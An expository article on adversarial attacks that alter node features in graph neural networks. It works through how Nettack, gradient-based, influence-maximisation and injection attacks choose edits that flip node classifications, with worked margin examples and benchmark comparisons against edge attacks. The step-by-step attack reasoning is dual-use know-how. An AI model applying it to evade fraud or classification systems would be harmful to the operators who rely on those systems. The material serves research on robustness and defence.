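# Adversarial changes to node features in graph neural networks, and whether explanation methods can detect them

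## Node features, graph neural networks and the terms of attack

A graph neural network is a neural network whose input is a graph, which consists of nodes, the edges that join them and, usually, a list of attributes for each node. One of its most common uses is node classification, in which the network learns from a few nodes whose classes are known and predicts the classes of the rest of a large graph. The classes might be the topics of scientific papers, the types of customers or the roles of proteins. The prediction for a node draws on its neighbours' attributes as well as its own. This often makes the prediction more accurate, but it also gives an attacker more ways to cause a wrong prediction.

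An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to a model's data that makes the model answer wrongly. On a graph, the attacker can add or remove edges, or leave the edges unchanged and alter the attributes of some nodes. Some explanation methods score how much each attribute contributed to a prediction, and these scores might help someone inspecting a suspicious prediction find the altered attributes.

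### A citation network as two tables

In a citation network, each paper is a node, and an edge joins two papers when one cites the other. For N papers, the adjacency matrix A is an N × N table with a 1 in row u and column v if an edge joins papers u and v, and a 0 otherwise. *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) introduced the model that most of the attack literature starts from. It ignores the direction of citations, so A is symmetric.

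The feature matrix X has one row per paper and one column for each word in a fixed vocabulary of D words. Entry X(u, i) is 1 if paper u contains word i and 0 otherwise. Each entry is a node feature. These features are binary, so an attacker can only flip them. Other datasets have real-valued features, such as TF-IDF weights, which increase with how often a word occurs in a document and decrease with how many documents contain it. An attacker can change a real-valued feature by any amount.

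The same three citation networks appear throughout the literature. The sizes below come from Kipf and Welling, and the feature types come from *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani, 2026). This is one of the most recent papers on feature attacks, and it still uses all three networks.

| Dataset | Papers | Edges | Classes | Features per paper | Feature type | Labelled papers used in training |
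|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,429 | 7 | 1,433 | binary | 140 |
| Citeseer | 3,327 | 4,732 | 6 | 3,703 | binary | 120 |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 44,338 | 3 | 500 | real-valued (TF-IDF) | 60 |

The last column reflects the usual practice of giving the model 20 labelled papers per class. Two results "on Cora" may concern different graphs and different kinds of feature change, so it helps to check which version of a dataset an experiment used. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) attacked Citeseer and Cora-ML, which is a different graph from Cora. They kept only the largest connected part of each network, leaving 2,110 papers in Citeseer and 2,810 in Cora-ML. Their method assumes binary features, whereas Mafi and colleagues treat Cora-ML's features as real-valued.

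### One layer, then two

A graph convolutional network (GCN) is a stack of layers. *Simplifying Graph Convolutional Networks* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) breaks each layer into three stages, and only the first involves the graph.

In that first stage the layer replaces each paper's list of features with a weighted average over the paper and its neighbours. Write x(v) for the list belonging to paper v and d(v) for the number of its neighbours. The new list is

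x(v) / (d(v) + 1) + Σ x(u) / √((d(v) + 1)(d(u) + 1)),

where the sum runs over the neighbours u of v. Suppose v has three neighbours. Its own list gets a weight of 1/4. A neighbour that also has three neighbours gets 1/4 as well, but a heavily cited neighbour with 99 gets only 1/20. Well-connected papers therefore count for less with each of their neighbours. (The weights need not add up to exactly 1, so "average" is a slight simplification.)

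The second stage multiplies the averaged list by a matrix of learned weights, W₁. Kipf and Welling used 16 hidden units for the citation networks, so this step reduces Cora's 1,433 numbers per paper to 16. The third stage applies a nonlinearity σ, usually ReLU, to each of those numbers. ReLU turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves the others unchanged.

The matrix Â holds the averaging weights. It is formed by adding 1 to every diagonal entry of A, so that each paper counts as its own neighbour, and then dividing the entry in row v and column u by √((d(v) + 1)(d(u) + 1)). The resulting entry, Â(v, u), is the weight of paper u's list in one round of averaging for paper v, and it is zero unless u is v or a neighbour of v. The product ÂX averages every paper's list at once.

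Two layers make up the standard model:

Z = softmax(Â σ(Â X W₁) W₂).

The second layer averages again, now over the 16-number lists, and W₂ turns the result into one score per class. Softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1 and keeps their order, so the class with the highest score is the prediction. Training adjusts W₁ and W₂ until the model gives high probability to the known classes of the labelled papers. More layers would bring in more distant papers, but Kipf and Welling got their best results with two or three, and two is still the usual choice.

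### Why neighbours help

Averaging over neighbours is useful when neighbours tend to belong to the same class, a tendency called homophily. Following earlier work, *Is Homophily a Necessity for Graph Neural Networks?* (2021) measures homophily by the fraction of edges that join two nodes with the same label, and calls a graph highly homophilous when the fraction is large, typically between 0.5 and 1. For the citation networks, *Large Scale Learning on Non-Homophilous Graphs* (2021) gives 0.81 for Cora, 0.74 for Citeseer and 0.80 for PubMed. Mafi and colleagues also test three less homophilous graphs, Texas, Wisconsin and Cornell, in which fewer than 30% of edges join nodes of the same class.

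Kipf and Welling's comparison suggests how much the neighbours contribute. On Cora, their GCN classified 81.5% of test papers correctly, while a network without the averaging step, which used only each paper's own words, classified 55.1% correctly. The gap was about as wide on Citeseer (70.3% against 46.5%) but much narrower on PubMed (79.0% against 71.4%), where a paper's own words are evidently better predictors of its class.

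Zügner and colleagues point out that this dependence could make the model either harder or easier to fool. A prediction based on many papers may be harder to change by editing one of them, but the same averaging means that an edit to one paper also affects the predictions for the papers around it.

### The linearised form

The nonlinearity makes the two-layer model awkward to analyse, since the effect of changing one feature depends on which hidden numbers happen to be above zero. Attackers commonly drop it. If σ does nothing, the model becomes

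softmax(Â Â X W₁ W₂) = softmax(Â² X W),

where W = W₁W₂ is a single matrix with one row per word and one column per class. *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* (2020) writes out the same steps and notes a practical gain: Â²X contains nothing learned, so one can compute it once and then treat the rest as an ordinary linear classifier.

Linearising the GCN seems to lose little accuracy. Wu and colleagues trained the linear model directly and measured 81.0% on Cora against 81.4% for their GCN, 71.9% against 70.9% on Citeseer, and 78.9% against 79.0% on PubMed. Similar accuracy does not guarantee that the two models agree about any particular paper or respond alike to a particular edit, so an attack worked out on the linear version must still be tested on the GCN. A simpler model that the attacker studies in place of the one under attack is called a surrogate model. Zügner and colleagues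 used the linear version as a surrogate in 2018, and Mafi and colleagues derive their attack from the same linearisation.

The matrix Â² has a direct reading. Its entry in row v and column u, written s(v, u) here, adds up the contributions of every two-step route from u to v, where a "step" may also consist of staying put. Consider four papers in a chain, v – u – w – x, with no other links. Row v of Â² comes out as follows:

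- 0.42 for v itself
- 0.34 for its neighbour u
- 0.14 for w, two steps away
- 0 for x, three steps away

These are the weights with which each paper's words enter the prediction for v. Written out in full, the score of class c at paper v is

score(v, c) = Σ s(v, u) · X(u, i) · W(i, c),

summed over all papers u and all words i. Each term is a product of three numbers: how much paper u counts for v, whether u contains word i, and how strongly word i speaks for class c. Everything more than two steps away drops out. That limit also holds for the original two-layer model with its nonlinearity, because each layer reaches only one step further. What the original model lacks is a fixed weight for each paper that is the same whatever the papers contain.

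### The terms of attack

A feature attack changes entries of X and leaves A unchanged. A structural attack changes A by adding or removing edges. Jin, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, also list the injection of fake nodes, which adds both features and edges and so fits neither category. Edges have received most of the attention. In their table of representative attacks, three of the fourteen entries involve changes to features. Work on defence also separates the two. *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026) defines robustness to structural changes and to feature changes separately, and proposes a GCN variant meant to withstand feature changes.

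The target node is the node whose prediction the attacker wants to change. A direct attack edits the target itself. An indirect attack, which Zügner and colleagues call an influencer attack, edits other nodes and relies on the averaging to carry the effect to the target. Their example is a fraudster who hijacks a few accounts to change how a system classifies an account he does not control. In the linearised two-layer model, an indirect attack can work only through nodes with a non-zero weight in the target's row of Â². Some attackers have no particular target and try to lower accuracy across the whole graph, but an inspector who asks why one node got its label is dealing with a targeted attack.

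Attacks also differ in when they happen. Evasion changes a model's input after training, while the weights stay fixed. Poisoning changes the data before training, so the weights may change too. The distinction is less clear on graphs than elsewhere because, in the citation experiments, the unlabelled papers are already present during training with their words and links, and only their labels are missing. Zügner and colleagues conclude that evasion is unrealistic in this setting, since the model has to be retrained on the altered graph. That seems right for a graph that someone classifies once, but less so for a service that trains a model and then keeps applying it as users edit their pages.

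Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In Jin and colleagues' scheme, a white-box attacker has the model's weights, training data and labels. A gray-box attacker lacks the weights but has the training labels, and can therefore train a surrogate model. A black-box attacker has neither the weights nor the training labels, but can read A and X and query the model for its outputs. The term "black-box" is not used consistently, however. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) describes the outside attacker as having only the model's predictions, which is much less access than Jin and colleagues' black-box attacker has.

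The budget, usually written Δ, caps the total change. For binary features it is a number of flips: if X′ is the altered matrix, then

Σ |X(u, i) − X′(u, i)| ≤ Δ.

Targeted experiments often use very small budgets. Mafi and colleagues allow between one and five feature flips per target, for targets that are papers with 1,433 or 3,703 features. For real-valued features, they limit the square root of the sum of the squared changes, because limiting the number of altered entries would not limit how much each one changes. Attackers often impose further conditions to make changes hard to notice, since a small budget alone does not ensure this.

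Finally, the margin tells the attacker how close the prediction is to changing. If c is the original class and c′ the class the attacker wants, then

margin = score(v, c′) − score(v, c).

The margin starts below zero because the model initially predicts c. Once it rises above zero, c′ scores higher than c and the model no longer predicts c. A paper that scores 2.0 for its original class and 1.4 for the attacker's class has a margin of −0.6, so the attacker must find edits that raise the margin by more than 0.6 in total. If any wrong class will do, the attacker sets c′ to the highest-scoring class other than c. If the scores come from a surrogate model, a positive margin is only an estimate of how the real model will behave.

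### What an explainer is for

An explainer is a method that scores which features, nodes or edges a given prediction depended on. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) presented an early and influential one for graph neural networks. Given a trained model and one of its predictions, it returns a small part of the graph and a small set of features that mattered most. In the paper's illustration, a model predicts that a person will take up basketball, and the explanation picks out the friends who enjoy ball games. The paper lists trust, transparency and finding a model's systematic mistakes as uses, but not detecting tampering. Explainers extend naturally to that task, but they look for the inputs a prediction depends on, which may not be the inputs somebody changed. If an attacker has flipped a prediction by switching on three words out of 1,433, the new prediction presumably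 depends on those words, so an explainer should score them highly and an inspector could read a short list instead of the whole row. However, unaltered features can also matter a great deal to a prediction, and some attacks delete a word, which leaves a 0 where the evidence used to be.

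## How small feature changes flip a prediction

The attacker's choice of words to alter partly determines how easily an inspector could find them. In the linearised GCN, that choice is simple enough to work out by hand. Zügner and colleagues built this calculation into Nettack, their 2018 attack, which can edit words and links together. Several later feature attacks reuse Nettack's scoring rule or replace one part of it.

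### The gain from one edit

In the linear model each class score is a sum over papers and words, so the margin between the attacker's class c′ and the original class c is one too:

margin = Σ s(v, u) · X(u, i) · [W(i, c′) − W(i, c)].

The bracket is the weight difference of word i. It is positive when the word counts for c′ more than for c, and negative in the opposite case. Each entry X(u, i) appears in exactly one term, so adding word i to paper u changes the margin by

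s(v, u) · [W(i, c′) − W(i, c)],

and deleting it changes the margin by the same amount with the opposite sign. The useful edits are therefore to add absent words with a positive weight difference and to delete present words with a negative one.

Neither factor involves any other entry of X, so making one edit doesn't change the gain from any other edit. The best set of three edits is therefore the three with the largest gains. A Cora paper has 1,433 possible flips and about 490 million possible sets of three, but the attacker only has to compute 1,433 products and sort them.

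This holds for a fixed pair of classes, but Nettack sets c′ to the wrong class that currently scores highest, so c′ can change between edits. To find the best edits over all wrong classes, an attacker could repeat the sort for each of the other six classes in Cora.

The attacker trains the linear surrogate on the unaltered graph to obtain W, then repeatedly makes the permitted edit with the largest gain until the budget runs out. An edit is permitted if it changes a paper the attacker controls and doesn't add a word that would look out of place beside the words already there. If the attacker can also change edges, each round it makes the better of the best word edit and the best edge edit.

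### Five words and three papers

Suppose the vocabulary has five words and three papers influence the prediction for the target v. Paper v has an influence of 0.5 on its own prediction and contains words 1 and 2. Neighbour a has an influence of 0.3 and contains words 1 and 4. Neighbour b has an influence of 0.2 and contains words 2 and 5. The table shows how flipping each entry changes the margin.

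| Word | Weight difference | Target v (0.5) | Neighbour a (0.3) | Neighbour b (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.9 | delete: +0.45 | delete: +0.27 | add: −0.18 |
| 2 | −0.6 | delete: +0.30 | add: −0.18 | delete: +0.12 |
| 3 | +0.8 | add: +0.40 | add: +0.24 | add: +0.16 |
| 4 | +0.5 | add: +0.25 | delete: −0.15 | add: +0.10 |
| 5 | +0.1 | add: +0.05 | add: +0.03 | delete: −0.02 |

Before the attack, the target's own words contribute 0.5 × (−0.9 − 0.6) = −0.75 to the margin. Neighbour a contributes 0.3 × (−0.9 + 0.5) = −0.12, and neighbour b contributes 0.2 × (−0.6 + 0.1) = −0.10. These sum to a margin of −0.97, so the model predicts the original class.

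The three largest gains all belong to the target:

- Deleting word 1 moves the margin from −0.97 to −0.52.
- Adding word 3 moves it to −0.12.
- Deleting word 2 moves it to +0.18, and the prediction flips.

No two edits would have been enough, because the two largest gains add up to only 0.85. Two of the three edits are deletions, so the target now contains only word 3.

The edit's effect depends as much on the influence of 0.5 as on the words. If v has d neighbours and each of those also has d neighbours, v's influence on its own prediction, s(v, v), is 1/(d + 1). This is 0.25 for a paper with three neighbours and 0.05 for one with 19, so the same edit has five times as much effect on the first. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) describe high-degree nodes as typically more resistant to attack and argue that the usual way of picking test targets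 includes too few of them.

### Why edges are harder to score

An edge edit changes Â, and with it the influence of several papers at once. In the chain v – u – w – x, the influences on v were 0.42, 0.34, 0.14 and 0. If the attacker adds an edge between v and x, the chain closes into a ring and the influences become:

- 0.33 for v itself
- 0.22 for u
- 0.22 for w
- 0.22 for x

With the new edge, all the words of x now count towards the prediction, the words of w count for more, and the words of v and u count for less. The edge also changes the gain from any later edit. For example, the gain from deleting a word from v falls from 0.42 to 0.33 times the word's weight difference.

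Zügner and colleagues derive a formula that updates each entry of Â² in constant time after an edge edit, which makes it practical to score every candidate edge. But the attacker has to rescore them all after each edit, and taking the best edge each time does not guarantee the best set of edges. Taking the best change each time does guarantee the best set when the attacker changes only features and c′ is fixed.

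Feature edits are independent only if the links stay fixed when the words change. Some systems build their links from the features, for example by joining similar items. *Coupled-Space Attacks against Random-Walk-based Anomaly Detection* (2023) treats a case of this kind and contrasts it with Nettack, where the structure stays fixed. When links are built from features, a word edit could also add or remove edges, and the simple sum would no longer give its full effect.

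### Real-valued features

For real-valued features, a common limit lets each feature move by at most ε. In the linear model, the best attack on the target's own features then raises every feature with a positive weight difference by ε and lowers every feature with a negative one by ε. The margin rises by

s(v, v) · ε · Σ |W(i, c′) − W(i, c)|.

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which researchers first developed for images. It moves each input by ε in the direction given by the sign of the gradient (the slope of the model's loss with respect to that input). In the linear model, the gradient of the margin with respect to one of the target's features is that feature's weight difference multiplied by s(v, v).

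Many small feature changes can together flip a prediction. Suppose a target with the same starting margin of −0.97 and the same influence of 0.5 has 1,000 features, each with a weight difference of size 0.2. Moving each feature by 0.01 in the direction that raises the margin adds 0.5 × 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 1.0. The margin becomes +0.03 and the prediction flips, although each feature contributed only 0.001.

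How the attacker measures the budget determines whether the change is spread out like this. If the budget limits the number of altered entries, a few large edits work best. If it limits the square root of the sum of squared changes, the measure that Mafi and colleagues use for real-valued features, many small edits work best. By that measure the attack above has size 0.01 × √1,000, or about 0.32. Putting all of it into one feature would have shifted the margin by only about 0.03. Under this limit, the best change to each feature is proportional to its weight difference. *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* changes only edges, but says that gradients with respect to the features would extend its method to them.

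One gradient step finds the optimum in the linear model because the gradient is the same everywhere. In the original GCN, the gradient changes whenever a hidden value crosses zero, so projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps. After each step, the attacker moves any features that exceed the limit back to the nearest permitted values and recomputes the gradient. *The Confidence Trap* (2026), a paper about attacks on the confidence of a model's predictions, proposes PGD with a size limit as the natural way to extend its edge attack to node features, but changes only edges.

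### Zeros and ones in a nonlinear model

Gradients are less reliable when the features are binary and the model is nonlinear. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, but the attacker has to change a feature from 0 to 1 or back. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, illustrate this with ReLU(x). At x = 0 they take the gradient to be 0, which suggests that raising x will do nothing, yet moving x to 1 raises the output by 1. A large gradient can also mislead by suggesting an increase to a feature that is already 1.

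Their remedy is to average the gradient over a path. The method, called integrated gradients, starts from a reference input x′ and moves in a straight line to the actual input x, adding up the gradients on the way. For feature i of a model F, the score is

(x(i) − x′(i)) · ∫ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x(i) dα,

with α running from 0 to 1. In practice the attacker evaluates the gradient at a limited number of points and takes the mean. Suppose the output is ReLU(x − 0.5), and the attacker wants to know what changing x from 0 to 1 will do. The gradient at 0 is 0. Along the path, the gradient is 0 for the first half and 1 for the second half, so the average is 0.5, which is exactly how much the output rises.

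Wu and colleagues use a matrix of all zeros as the reference for possible deletions and a matrix of all ones for possible additions. They compute a score for every permitted flip, sort the words and the edges by their scores, and work down the two lists until the budget runs out. They calculate the scores only once, at the start, whereas Nettack recalculates its scores after each edit. Twenty points along the path gave a good approximation in the example they plot, and they use more points for targets whose predictions have small margins.

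The averaging is exact for one feature but only approximate for many. Along the path from an all-zero matrix, every word in the graph appears gradually at the same time, while the attacker plans to flip only one. If two words affect the same hidden number, the path mixes their effects. The linear model avoids this problem because its gradient is constant, and integrated gradients give each permitted flip the same size of effect as Nettack's formula does. In the nonlinear model, Wu and colleagues found that an attack using averaged gradients left 0% of 100 Cora targets correctly classified, compared with 4% for an otherwise similar attack using plain gradients. Both attacks could edit edges as well as words.

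Integrated gradients was originally a method for explaining a neural network's predictions by dividing the network's output among its inputs. An attacker who uses it to choose edits may therefore run almost the same calculation as an inspector who later examines the edited graph.

### Editing the neighbours

In an indirect attack, the attacker cannot edit the target's own features, so the target's column of the table does not apply, but the other gains stay the same. In the five-word example, an attacker who controls only a and b can make six useful edits. The edits to a gain 0.27 + 0.24 + 0.03 = 0.54, and those to b gain 0.12 + 0.16 + 0.10 = 0.38. All six edits together move the margin from −0.97 to −0.05, which is still negative, so the attack fails however large the budget is.

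With a real vocabulary, the attacker could add many more words, but each edit would still have a smaller effect than the same edit to the target. Influence also falls with distance, as it did in the chain of four papers. Zügner and colleagues tested indirect attacks by letting the attacker alter five randomly chosen neighbours of the target. These attacks, which could change edges as well as words, succeeded less often than direct ones.

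### Choosing which papers to edit

An attacker who wants to lower accuracy across the whole graph must choose which papers to edit as well as which words. In *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, Ma, Ding and Mei (2020) study how to do this without access to the model's weights or predictions. Their attacker can see the links and edit a few nodes, but not the best-connected ones, which represent celebrity accounts on a social network.

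Their answer uses random walks. A walker at a node stays put or moves to one of its neighbours, all with equal probability. Let M be the matrix of these probabilities. The entry of M² in row j and column i is the probability that a walker starting at j is at i after two steps. The sum of column i is the expected number of walkers at i after two steps if one starts at every node. Ma and colleagues call this score RWCS, for random walk column sum, and select the nodes with the highest values. In the four-paper chain, the two middle papers each score 1.19 and the two end papers each score 0.81, so the attacker would edit the middle ones first.

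The score can rank nodes without the model because of how a GCN combines features. If the GCN averages over neighbours with equal weights, the effect of node i's features on node j's output is, on average, the walk probability from j to i multiplied by the learned weights, which are the same for every pair of nodes. Ma and colleagues also assume that every node's label follows the same distribution. The expected rise in the model's loss from editing node i is then node i's column sum multiplied by a constant, which does not affect the ranking.

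In tests of the score on Citeseer, the loss rose almost in proportion to the size of the feature change, but the number of wrong predictions soon stopped growing. This happened because high-scoring nodes tend to influence the same parts of the graph, and once a prediction is wrong, further changes raise the loss without producing another error. The corrected version, GC-RWCS, lists for each node the 30 others that influence it most. It picks the node that appears on the most lists, drops those lists from the count, excludes the chosen node's immediate neighbours, and repeats.

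This part of the method needs only the links, but Ma and colleagues also used gradients from the model under attack to design the feature edits. They averaged the gradients over all nodes to choose which words to change and in which direction, as a substitute for what an attacker might know about the subject. They consider this very limited information, and it may be, but the experiment is not entirely black-box. The experiments added the same fixed change to 2% of the features of every selected node, which on Cora means 28 words on about 27 papers. This does not keep binary features binary, since adding 1 to a word that is already present makes its entry 2.

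A later paper, *Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem* (2021), treats the choice of nodes as influence maximisation, the problem of finding a small group of people from whom an idea or product would spread furthest. In *GAIM*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) combine this approach with the choice of features, so each selected node gets its own edits.

GAIM starts with a linear surrogate. For a candidate node i and a nearby node j, each feature has a coefficient equal to the influence of i on j multiplied by the weight difference. The best value for a feature is the highest allowed if its coefficient is positive and the lowest allowed if it is negative. The gain from an edit is the coefficient multiplied by the change in the feature. The attacker keeps the edits with the largest gains, up to the feature budget, and checks whether they would flip j.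 This extends Nettack's rule to real-valued features. With bounds of 0 and 1 and a budget of three, it would choose the same three edits to the target in the five-word example.

The same edits to node i have to work on many neighbours, and edits that push one neighbour towards class 2 may stop another from reaching class 5. For each wrong class, GAIM therefore counts how many neighbours the attacker could push into it by editing i. The highest count is the node's influence score. The final edits to i are those that occur most often in the separate solutions for its neighbours. The attacker then selects the highest-scoring nodes, without counting any neighbour twice.

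With changes to 2% of the features of 1% of the nodes, GAIM, which chooses edits separately for each node, reduced a GCN's accuracy on Cora to about 67%. A version that applied the same change to every attacked node, with the same limits, reduced it only to about 78%. Yang and colleagues call the attack black-box because it needs neither the weights nor the predictions of the target model. However, the attacker needs labels to train the surrogate, so the attacker would be gray-box under Jin and colleagues' classification.

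Mafi and colleagues reach a formula for the whole graph in SepAttack (2026). They fix the total size of the change and ask how to distribute it over nodes and features so that the linear model's scores move as far as possible. The answer is a simple product. The change to feature i of node u is proportional to

√(d(u) + 1) · w(i),

where w is the direction in feature space to which the learned weights respond most strongly. A paper with 99 neighbours therefore receives five times as much change as a paper with three.

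The first factor comes from the averaging step. Averaging over neighbours reduces most patterns of change, because increases in one place cancel decreases in another. A pattern proportional to √(d(u) + 1) passes through any number of layers unchanged. Similarly, on a connected graph, the column sum in RWCS becomes proportional to d(u) + 1 as the number of steps grows. Both patterns give more weight to well-connected nodes, which Ma and colleagues put off limits. For an attacker who controls only some nodes, Mafi and colleagues apply the same proportions to those nodes, but they do not claim that this is optimal. For binary features, they rank the possible flips by the product and make the highest-ranked ones.

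SepAttack needs the weights but no gradients, and Mafi and colleagues report that it ran up to about 70 times faster than Nettack on single targets. Its objective is a less reliable guide to wrong predictions than Nettack's margin, which determines whether a particular prediction flips. SepAttack's objective is high whenever the scores move a lot in any direction. Reversing the sign of every change gives the same value, even if one of the two versions strengthens the prediction of the correct class.

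### Choosing words for an injected node

All these attacks assume the attacker can edit the features of at least some existing nodes. *The Confidence Trap* questions this assumption for banking, where a fraudster could make fake transactions but would find it hard to change a recorded age. Zhao and Zhang (2025), in *Highly Imperceptible Black-Box Graph Injection Attacks with Reinforcement Learning*, make a similar point about transaction frequency. The objection is weaker where users write their own profiles or product descriptions.

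Zhao and Zhang solve this by adding a fake node, linking it to the target and choosing its features freely. With a linear surrogate, Nettack's rule would be easy to apply here. Once the nodes are linked, every word on the fake node has the same influence on the target, so the attacker would add the words with the largest weight differences. In the five-word example, these are word 3, then word 4, then word 5.

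Zhao and Zhang assume that the attacker has no surrogate and can only query the real model. Their method, TEANI, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices by trial and reward. The program's input is the target's neighbourhood and the words already on the fake node, and it adds one word at a time. After each word, it queries the model and receives a reward equal to the rise in the target's classification loss, with a bonus if the prediction becomes wrong. It stops when the prediction flips or the word budget runs out. Another training term favours fake nodes whose words leave the target similar to its surroundings.

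Rewarding every word gives the program more information than a single reward at the end. The program estimates the gain from each word by experiment, while the linear surrogate provides it directly. However, the new link changes the graph's structure and could shift the prediction even if the fake node had no words, so a successful injection does not show that the words were responsible.

### Retraining on the altered data

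So far the weights have stayed fixed. Under poisoning they may change too, because the model is trained on the edited data. The attacker must then find the edits that maximise the margin, when the margin itself depends on the weights learned from those edits. Testing even one set of edits exactly would require training a new model.

Nettack avoids most of this work. The attacker trains the surrogate once on the unaltered graph and chooses all the edits as if W were fixed. The real model then trains on the altered graph. Zügner and colleagues found that direct attacks on Cora-ML that could change both words and edges still made almost every target's prediction wrong after retraining. More recently, Ngo and colleagues found that Nettack, with a budget of one change, caused errors on 29.6% of Cora targets when the GCN's weights stayed fixed and on 33.5% when the GCN was retrained. Neither result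 is for feature changes alone, but both suggest that retraining does little to undo an attack that treats the weights as fixed.

There is a further reason to expect this for feature attacks, which is that training depends only on the predictions for labelled papers. In a two-layer GCN, those predictions depend only on the words of papers within two steps. If the attacker edits a paper with no labelled paper within two steps, the training calculation does not change. The weights can then differ only because of the random starting point or the separate set of papers used to decide when training stops, so poisoning and evasion amount to the same attack. If there is a labelled paper nearby, the edited words also affect its prediction. The model may then learn slightly different weights for those words, so the gains the attacker calculated are only estimates.

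Metattack, a later method by Zügner and Günnemann, deals with the nested problem directly by taking gradients through the training process itself to calculate how each edit would change the result of training. It is designed to lower accuracy across the graph. According to *Coupled-Space Attacks against Random-Walk-based Anomaly Detection*, Metattack can extend to node features, but only binary ones.

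## How strong feature attacks are compared with edge attacks

Researchers have long considered edge attacks stronger than feature attacks, largely because of a 2018 comparison. A 2026 benchmark reports almost equal success rates for the two, but it is unclear whether its feature attacks changed only features.

### The 2018 comparison

Zügner and colleagues ran three versions of Nettack on Cora-ML. One could change only words, one only edges, and one both. For each number of changes, they plotted the average margin of the best wrong class over the original class. Edge changes raised the margin faster than word changes did. The combined version raised it fastest, bringing the average above zero after about three changes.

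The plot shows margins in the linear surrogate, not how often the real GCN made mistakes. Nettack also limited the word attack by rejecting words that would look out of place in the paper, and it required the edge attack to preserve the graph's overall degree distribution. The gap between the two attacks therefore depends partly on how strict each rule was.

For the real GCN, retrained after the attack, Zügner and colleagues report results only for Nettack changing both edges and features, with a budget equal to the target's degree plus two. Direct attacks reduced the share of correctly classified targets from 90% to 1% on Cora-ML and from 88% to 2% on Citeseer. Attacks through five neighbours reduced it to 67% and 62%, respectively. Nettack is therefore very effective, but these results don't separate the effect of changing words from the effect of changing edges.

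Even so, the view that edges matter more became common. In *CoG*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2021) describe edge attacks as more effective and suggest that a GCN relies more on links than on features. They also think feature attacks are harder to carry out. For example, an attacker who changes a person's birthday on a social network also has to change their age.

Their defence follows from this view and combines a model that relies mostly on the links with one that relies mostly on the features. In one version, the second model ignores the original links and joins papers with similar words instead. When Metattack changed edges with a budget of 20% on Cora, a GCN's accuracy fell from 83.5% to 59.6%, but the combination's fell only from 84.3% to 76.9%. The second model does not take the altered edges as input, but they can still affect it indirectly, because each model's most confident predictions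 become training labels for the other. A word attack changes the input of both models. However, Wu and colleagues also tested mixtures of word and edge changes within the same 20% budget and found that the defence still worked well.

### What one edge brings with it

The linear model shows why adding one edge can have as much effect as editing several words. Editing a word changes one entry of X, while adding an edge brings in every word of the new neighbour and, in a two-layer model, the words of that neighbour's neighbours.

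Suppose that every paper has three neighbours and that the graph has no short loops. Around the target, the weight differences of each paper's words add up to −2. The influences on the target add up to 1, so the margin is −2. The attacker links the target to a distant paper from class c′, where each paper's words add up to +2. Three things then happen:

- The new neighbour and its three neighbours get a combined influence of 0.214.
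- The combined influence of the target and its old surroundings falls from 1 to 0.867.
- The margin becomes 0.214 × 2 − 0.867 × 2 = −1.31, a gain of 0.69.

The target's influence on its own prediction was 0.25 before the attack, so adding a word with a weight difference of 0.8 would have gained only 0.20. The edge has about three and a half times that effect. To match it, a single word would need a weight difference of about 2.8, which is more than the total for all the words of a typical paper in this example.

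This makes edges stronger per change, but one edge and one word probably should not count as equal changes. An average Cora paper has four neighbours, so one new edge enlarges its neighbourhood by a quarter, while one new word alters one of 1,433 entries. The effort required of the attacker can also differ greatly. Someone who writes their own profile can change ten words as easily as one, but may need another user's consent to create a link. In the example, four strong words would have more effect than the edge.

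Comparing attacks at equal budgets therefore shows only whether feature or edge changes do more damage per change. Judging which attack is more dangerous in practice would require comparing attacks that take the same effort or that a defender would notice equally often.

### The 2026 benchmark

Ngo and colleagues ran feature versions of Nettack, FGA (Fast Gradient Attack), PGD, PR-BCD and SGA. FGA follows the gradients of a surrogate GCN. PR-BCD saves memory by optimising one random block of possible changes at a time, and SGA searches only a small part of the graph around the target.

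They attacked four undefended models on Cora, Citeseer and PubMed, with budgets of one to five changes. Besides the GCN, the models were GraphSAGE and GIN, which combine neighbours' features in different ways, and PNA, which uses several ways at once. In each experiment they chose 50 targets that the model had classified correctly:

- the ten with the most neighbours
- the ten with the fewest neighbours
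- the ten where the correct class had the largest lead
- the ten where it had the smallest lead
- ten chosen at random

They used five different splits of each dataset into training, validation and test nodes, with three runs per split.

Nettack had the best average rank (1.52) and FGA the second best (2.56). PR-BCD often did better than both against the GCN on Cora and Citeseer, but did poorly on PubMed and against the other models. On Cora, the feature version of Nettack made the GCN misclassify 29.3% of targets with one change, 57.1% with three and 63.3% with five. When the GCN was retrained on the altered data, the figures were 33.5%, 58.9% and 63.3%.

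Retraining made more difference on Citeseer, where the rate for one change rose from 25.1% to 34.1%. Some of this increase may be unrelated to the attack. Ten of the 50 targets were close to being misclassified before the attack, and retraining from a different random starting point could change some of those predictions even on unaltered data.

The table compares feature and edge versions of the same attacks. It shows the percentage of targets that the GCN misclassified after one change, without retraining.

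| Attack | Cora, feature | Cora, edge | Citeseer, feature | Citeseer, edge | PubMed, feature | PubMed, edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGA | 27.2 | 27.9 | 24.0 | 25.5 | 36.8 | 35.6 |
| Nettack | 29.3 | 29.6 | 25.1 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 33.7 |
| PGD | 29.6 | 29.3 | 27.7 | 25.5 | 35.1 | 34.1 |
| PR-BCD | 31.1 | 32.1 | 27.9 | 34.5 | 30.1 | 29.6 |
| SGA | 28.5 | 26.3 | 22.7 | 23.5 | 35.1 | 34.3 |

Nettack's feature version did better than its edge version in eight of the 15 comparisons and worse in seven. The two also seem to perform similarly at larger budgets. Across all four models, three datasets and five budgets, the feature version's results average 48.8%. Ngo and colleagues report an average of 49.1% for the edge version on undefended models.

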